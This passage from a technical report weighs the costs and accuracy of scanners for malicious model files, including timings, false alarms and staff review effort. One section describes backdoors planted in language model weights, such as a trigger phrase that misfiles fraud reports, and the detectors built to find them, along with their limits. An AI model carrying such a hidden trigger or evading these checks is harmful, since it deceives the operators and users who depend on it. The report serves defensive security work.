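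These figures are rough because both the prevalence and the error rates depend on the sample, but even a scanner with a false positive rate below 1% produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. A flagged model should stay blocked until someone has looked at it, but the gate's message shouldn't call it malware. Staff who repeatedly see "malware found" on harmless models will stop believing the message.

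A pass is easier to overrate. With ModelScan's rates and the same prevalence, about one passed model in 95,000 would be malicious, compared with one in 8,350 before the scan. That is an improvement, but the risk is low mostly because attacks are rare. A scanner that passed every file without reading it would also be right 99.99% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore useless for judging a scanner, and a buyer should ask the vendor for the false negative rate and the files used to measure it.

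The calculation also assumes that the company's models resemble a random selection from the hub. An attacker targeting a particular bank will make a model that the bank is likely to choose, and nobody can use a survey of Hugging Face to estimate how often that happens.

### Backdoors in the weights

All these results concern code, templates or hidden programs in a model's files. Qin and colleagues treat backdoors in the weights as a separate risk that DITTO doesn't address.

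Suppose an attacker altered the bank's message sorter so that it filed any fraud report containing a certain odd phrase under "general enquiries". The altered safetensors file could have the same length as the clean one and the same header, with the same tensor names and shapes, and differ only in some of the numbers. A file scanner cannot check whether those numbers are right, so it would report both files as clean.

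Researchers have long looked for backdoors in classification models by searching for a small change to the input that pushes almost every example into the same category. If a small change does this for only one category, that category is probably the attacker's target. Language models are harder to check because the trigger could be any phrase and the model has no fixed list of answers.

*BAIT* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by searching for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed response tends to predict each word of it from the words before, even when the trigger is absent. The detector therefore tries many first words and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

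In 2026 Microsoft researchers reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language models tend to memorise the examples an attacker used to plant a backdoor. Their scanner prompts a model to reproduce such text, then tests fragments of it for unusual patterns in the model's internal attention and output. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored models without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

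Both methods suit backdoors that make the model produce a fixed, recognisable output. A backdoor that makes a coding model write slightly less secure programs has no single output to search for, so it is harder to detect. Researchers plant most of the backdoors they test on, so it is unclear how well a detector would do against an attacker who had studied it.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of network, even a full inspection of the weights won't reveal it. The proof rules out a detector that could certify any given model as clean, though it doesn't show that ordinary attackers build such backdoors.

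A backdoor test is still worth running on a model used to make important decisions, particularly if it comes from a little-known publisher. The audit record should list the detector and the kinds of backdoor it can find.

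## What scanning costs in time, computing and staff work

Most scans finish in seconds, but a scanning gate can still delay releases, which is a common objection to it. Copying a large model to the scanner can take much longer than the scan, and a false alarm can hold up a release until somebody has time to investigate it.

Qin and colleagues timed the four scanners in their benchmark on a MacBook with an Apple M5 Pro chip. The models ranged from 42 bytes to 31.7 GB. On average, ModelScan took 0.16 seconds per model, PickleScan 0.21 and Fickling 0.25. DITTO took 4.2 seconds, and its language model accounted for 96% of that time. At these speeds, PickleScan would scan all 1,051 models in under four minutes, and DITTO would take about 74 minutes. Scanning a single model with either would add little time to a pipeline that already takes several minutes.

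DITTO's speed depends mostly on the language model and the service that runs it. The average time fell to 1.1 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1-nano, the model that missed 24 attacks. DITTO's extracts averaged about 28,000 tokens (the units of text providers usually charge for), so scanning 1,000 models would use about 28 million tokens.

### One scanner, three very different times

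Two other studies timed some of the same scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) introduced ModelShield, which runs each model in a virtual machine and monitors what it does. In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues tested three scanners at eBay on files they had built themselves.

| Scanner | DITTO's tests (average) | ModelShield's tests (median) | eBay's tests (median) |
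| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fickling | 0.25 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| PickleScan | 0.21 s | 0.07 s | not tested |
| ModelScan | 0.16 s | 2.33 s | 14.30 s |
| ModelAudit | not tested | 2.45 s | 0.96 s |
| DITTO | 4.21 s | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | not tested | 12.34 s | not tested |

ModelScan's times differ by a factor of almost 90. The teams used different files and machines, and eBay's team did not record its hardware. eBay's times include starting the program, which may explain much of ModelScan's 14 seconds. If so, a pipeline that starts ModelScan separately for each of 30 files would take about seven minutes, while a single scan of the whole folder would start the program only once. Promptfoo's sample pipeline for proposed changes starts its scanner once per file.

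Scan times also vary widely between files. In ModelShield's tests, PickleScan took 0.07 seconds or less on half the models, but its average was 3.3 seconds and its slowest scan took two minutes. If a team bases its time limit on the typical file, scans of the slowest files will fail, and a gate that fails closed will block those models.

### Reading the instructions or reading everything

Pickle scanners are fast because they skip most of the file. A modern PyTorch file is an archive with an index, so the scanner can read the pickle instructions without reading the tensors. It then compares a few names with a list. In DITTO's tests, even a record of every loading step averaged only 707 KB. Checking the layout of a safetensors file is also fast, since the program only has to read the header.

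Some checks, including antivirus scans, digests and searches for passwords, have to read every byte, so they take longer on larger models. Reading a 140 GB model takes 70 seconds from a drive that delivers 2 GB a second, and almost 12 minutes from one that delivers 200 MB a second. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* shows how to switch off individual checks, using the check on the distribution of the weights as its example. A team that does this to save time should say so in the scan record, because the scan will no longer cover everything readers would expect from the product's name.

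Running the model takes even more time and computing. ModelShield loads it, gives it some input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to the internet. Nine in ten scans finished within 35.5 seconds, and one machine could process about 4,856 models a day, not counting downloads. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models from the PickleBall study, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, including 23 whose code ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as an attack, such as printing a message. It would work better as a second check on models that another scanner has flagged than as the only check.

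### Moving a 140 GB model

Large language models are often too big to copy around casually. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, the sums are:

```
size             70 billion × 2 bytes  = 140 GB
in bits          140 GB × 8            = 1,120 gigabits
at 1 Gbit/s      1,120 seconds         = 18 min 40 s
at 10 Gbit/s     112 seconds           = 1 min 52 s
```

Copying the model to a runner (a machine that carries out a pipeline's steps) can take thousands of times longer than checking its pickle instructions. Uploading it to a vendor over a 100 Mbit/s office line would take more than three hours. These transfer times are minimums, because other traffic usually shares the connection.

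The bank has to download the model once and copy it to the production server anyway, so scanning it on the machine that downloaded it adds no transfer time. If three pipeline stages each fetch their own copy just for scanning, they add 56 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. For a small model like the bank's message sorter, perhaps 500 MB, three copies would add 12 seconds.

For large models it makes sense to run the scanner in the same data centre as the registry or on the machine that already holds the download. Another option is to download only some of the files. PyPI's *Static scanning library for detecting malicious code, backdoors, and other security risks*, the package page for ModelAudit, lists selective downloads for models on Hugging Face. This saves time, but the scan covers only the downloaded files, and a gate has to treat the rest as unscanned.

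### Product limits

| Tool | Documented limit | Effect on large models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's registry scan | 10 GB per file, one scan a week | A file can hold about 5 billion parameters at two bytes each |
| Palo Alto Networks' client | Up to 4 GB of memory per scan; 10 minutes to download a model from cloud storage, by default | Four scans at once may need 16 GB; a 1 Gbit/s link can deliver at most 75 GB in time |
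| Promptfoo's ModelAudit | A 30-minute time limit in the example for models of 8 GB or more | The pipeline's own time limit must be at least as long |
| ModelShield | 5 GB per file and 5 minutes per scan | Many language models would have to come in several files |

Microsoft's limit causes the most trouble for GGUF files. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 35 GB, often in one file. Microsoft also sells an add-on that scans stored files for malware, and has announced an increase in the add-on's size limit from 2 GB to 50 GB. The new limit would cover the GGUF file, but a malware scan doesn't replace a check of the chat template.

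The registry scan may not stay free. As of June 2026, it was still in preview, and Microsoft warned that the licensing could change on general release. The security plan that includes the scan can already incur other charges.

Default time limits can make the scan of a large model fail every time. Palo Alto Networks sets a default download limit of ten minutes, which customers can change. Its example uses 30 minutes, enough to download 140 GB at 1 Gbit/s. One Promptfoo example sets a 30-minute scan limit, and another allows three attempts of ten minutes each. A team that copied both into one job could wait half an hour while all three attempts ran out of time.

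### Staff time for 1,000 harmless models

The largest cost is usually the time people spend on harmless models. Suppose a company scans 1,000 harmless pickle models and sends a person every model that the scanner either flags or can't read. If *c* is the scanning coverage and *f* the false positive rate, the number of reviews is:

1,000 × (1 − *c*) + 1,000 × *c* × *f*

With the rates from the DITTO benchmark, this gives:

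| Scanner | No verdict | Flagged | Reviews | Hours at 15 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 207 | 793 × 4.9% = 39 | 246 | 62 |
| PickleScan | 17 | 983 × 28.7% = 282 | 299 | 75 |
| Fickling, default list | 11 | 989 × 99.5% = 984 | 995 | 249 |
| DITTO | 0 | 1,000 × 0.7% = 7 | 7 | 2 |

DITTO is about 20 times slower than PickleScan, so scanning 1,000 models with it takes a little over an hour more computing time. It saves an estimated 73 hours of staff time.

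The 15-minute figure comes from *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a program that searches code for bugs. About three-quarters of the alarms were false, and a second person checked every alarm the first reviewer dismissed. Alarms about model files may take less time, because a reviewer sometimes has to look up only one import. At one minute each, PickleScan's 299 reviews would take about five hours. A model that the scanner couldn't open could take far longer than 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to unpack it first.

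The number of reviews is uncertain too. The published coverage includes the malicious models, and using only the harmless ones would give 257 reviews for ModelScan, 294 for PickleScan and 7 for DITTO. More importantly, the benchmark isn't a random sample, and PickleScan's false positive rate has ranged from 6.3% to 100% in other tests.

The ModelShield study ran the static scanners on 10,000 ordinary, recent Hugging Face uploads, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Eight were malicious and 557 were false alarms. That is about 56 false alarms per 1,000 models, which would take 14 hours to review. This rate is well below the benchmark estimates for ModelScan and PickleScan, but the sample included several file formats, and the count leaves out models that the scanners failed to read. The rate is a better guide for a company that downloads all kinds of models, while the benchmark estimates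 suit one that mainly handles awkward pickle files.

A second scanner can save some of this work by checking files the first one didn't finish analyzing. In Lan and colleagues' tests, ModelScan didn't finish analyzing 48 malicious groups of files and 20 harmless ones. ModelAudit caught all 48 malicious groups but also flagged all 20 harmless ones, so a person would still have to check every group.

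A language model can also check the alarms first. On 433 alarms at Tencent, methods that combined a language model with conventional analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false ones and kept most of the real bugs. Across all the methods Du and colleagues tested, checking an alarm cost between 0.1 and 12 cents, so checking PickleScan's 282 alarms would cost at most about $34. The Tencent alarms concerned ordinary programming mistakes, though, whereas someone who writes a malicious model can also write text to mislead the language model.

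### How many false alarms people will tolerate

The yearly workload depends mainly on how many models a company takes in. A bank that adopts five pickle models a month would have one or two PickleScan alarms to review a year, which is about 22 minutes of work. The delay may be longer than the review, because an alarm late on Friday could hold up a release until Monday. A team that takes in thousands of models needs a far lower false alarm rate.

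At the larger scale, Python's public package site, PyPI, introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because the maintainers couldn't keep up with the false positives. They had about 20 minutes a week to handle them, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found that the maintainers wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001% for checks after publication, and an even lower one for checks that block a package. DITTO's rate of 0.7% is 700 times the 0.001% limit.

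A company checks fewer files than a public package registry, so it can accept a much higher false positive rate. *One Detector Fits All* tested one malware detector on the PyPI registry and at a large software company. Set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 43% of the malicious packages on PyPI and raised about two false alarms a day. Set to 10%, it would have found 91%, but with nearly 250 false alarms a day. At the company, which used 1,596 package releases over 37 days, the 10% setting produced 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which a single engineer could deal with in minutes.

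Studies of security checks on ordinary code suggest that too many false alarms make people abandon a tool. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviewed research on programs that search code for security flaws, and more than two-thirds of the papers described false positives as a problem for developers. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reports the same share, nearly twice that of the next most common complaint, poor output. These figures count papers, so they don't measure how many developers ignore alarms. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) cites studies in which developers switched off or avoided tools they found confusing or too much work.

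An alarm that people often ignore can still be useful. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which developers accepted only about a third of the software updates that a program proposed, yet their projects updated 1.6 times as often as projects without such proposals. Ignoring proposals is acceptable for routine updates, which can wait. A gate on model files, however, blocks the release, so every false alarm either takes up somebody's time or leads the team to look for a way around the gate.

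### Upkeep and rescans

A disconnected scanner needs regular rule updates even in months when nobody brings in a model. If each update takes three hours to carry in, test and switch on, updating every 28 days would take 39 hours a year, and updating weekly would take 156. For a bank with only a few PickleScan reviews a month, the updates would take far more time than the reviews. This is a good reason to scan public models on a connected network and reserve the disconnected scanner for models that can't leave its network.

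The software around the scanner needs maintenance too. DITTO takes its allowlist from the version of PyTorch installed on the machine, so upgrading PyTorch can change which steps reach the language model. ModelShield needs working copies of the libraries that models use. Its five ready-made environments covered 99.8% of the models, but it initially missed five malicious models from the PickleBall study because packages were missing. It detected all five once those packages were installed. On a closed network, staff would have to bring in each missing package from outside.

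New rules also mean rescanning old models. For a registry of 2,000 pickle models with an average size of 10 GB, the times on one machine would be roughly:

| Task | Time |
| --- | --- |
| PickleScan | 7 minutes |
| DITTO | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| ModelShield | 10 hours |
| Copying every model over a 1 Gbit/s link | 44 hours |

A company can avoid the copying by scanning inside the registry's own network. It could also keep a separate copy of each model's small parts (the pickle instructions, configuration, templates and code, for example) and rescan only those. That would be quick, but it would miss anything outside the extracted parts, such as the program hidden after the weights in the Mir2k models. If the extraction tool unpacked a file wrongly, every later rescan would use the faulty copy.

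The new rules may then flag models already in service. If they flag 1% of the 2,000, staff have 20 models to review, which takes about five hours at 15 minutes each. These reviews can be more urgent than those at intake because the models are in use.

### Ways to spend less

**Reusing verdicts.** The bank can reuse a scan verdict when another team asks for files with the same digest. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a product that does something similar. It recognises the same model in different storage services by its contents, but treats two teams' copies as separate models if the teams give them different names.

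Reusing a verdict mainly saves staff reviews and repeated copies. It saves less computing than one might expect, because calculating a digest requires reading the whole file and a pickle scan doesn't.

The main risk is an outdated verdict. The small package scanner described in Docs.rs' *sandbox-scan 0.1.1* stores the version of its rules with each verdict and ignores verdicts from older versions. The bank's signed verdicts already record the scanner and policy versions, so its registry could ignore outdated verdicts in the same way. With DITTO, the registry would also need the versions of PyTorch and the language model.

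If the bank scans each model once, at intake, later stages can compare digests instead of repeating the scan. The bank then misses problems that only newer rules would detect, but scheduled rescans can catch most of them. To find models due for a rescan, it can use Palo Alto Networks' command-line tool to list approved models last scanned before a given date.

**Reviewing only what changed.** Wolfi, a Linux distribution, compares the alerts for each new package with those for the previous version. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) reports that Wolfi's maintainers review only new alerts rated high or critical, and hold back the update until they have cleared them. A company that regularly updates a YOLO model could approve the model's use of `getattr` once and then review only new findings. However, an attacker could use the same function for something else in the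 next version. Comparing how the file uses each function, as recorded by DITTO, would be safer than comparing only the function names.

The bank could check models from riskier sources more strictly. It could give a safetensors model from an established publisher a layout check and a template comparison, which take seconds. It could scan a pickle model from an unknown account with two tools, run it in an isolated machine and have somebody read its code. This puts staff time where an attack is most likely. However, an attacker who steals a known publisher's account gets the lighter checks. A publisher's reputation can justify skipping a manual review, but not an automatic scan that takes a fifth of a second.

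Some tools that update software dependencies have a "cooldown" setting, which delays new versions and groups them so staff have fewer to review. For models, a week's delay would also give others time to report a malicious upload like the fake Privacy Filter. But the company would get improvements and security fixes a week later, and the delay wouldn't help against an attack that nobody else had noticed.

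Refusing pickle files would remove the need to review them, but staff would have to find safetensors copies, convert models or handle requests for exceptions. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of the popular new repositories they surveyed. If a company's 1,000 models followed that pattern, with one pickle file in each affected repository, PickleScan would lead to about 28 reviews, or seven hours of work.

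A restricted loader is a less drastic option, but it creates follow-up work too. PickleBall refused 51 of the 252 harmless models in the tests by Kellas and colleagues. ModelScan raised 16 false alarms when ModelShield's team ran it on the same files. At 15 minutes each, PickleBall's refusals would take nearly 13 hours of work and ModelScan's false alarms would take four. However, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, while ModelScan missed nine of them.
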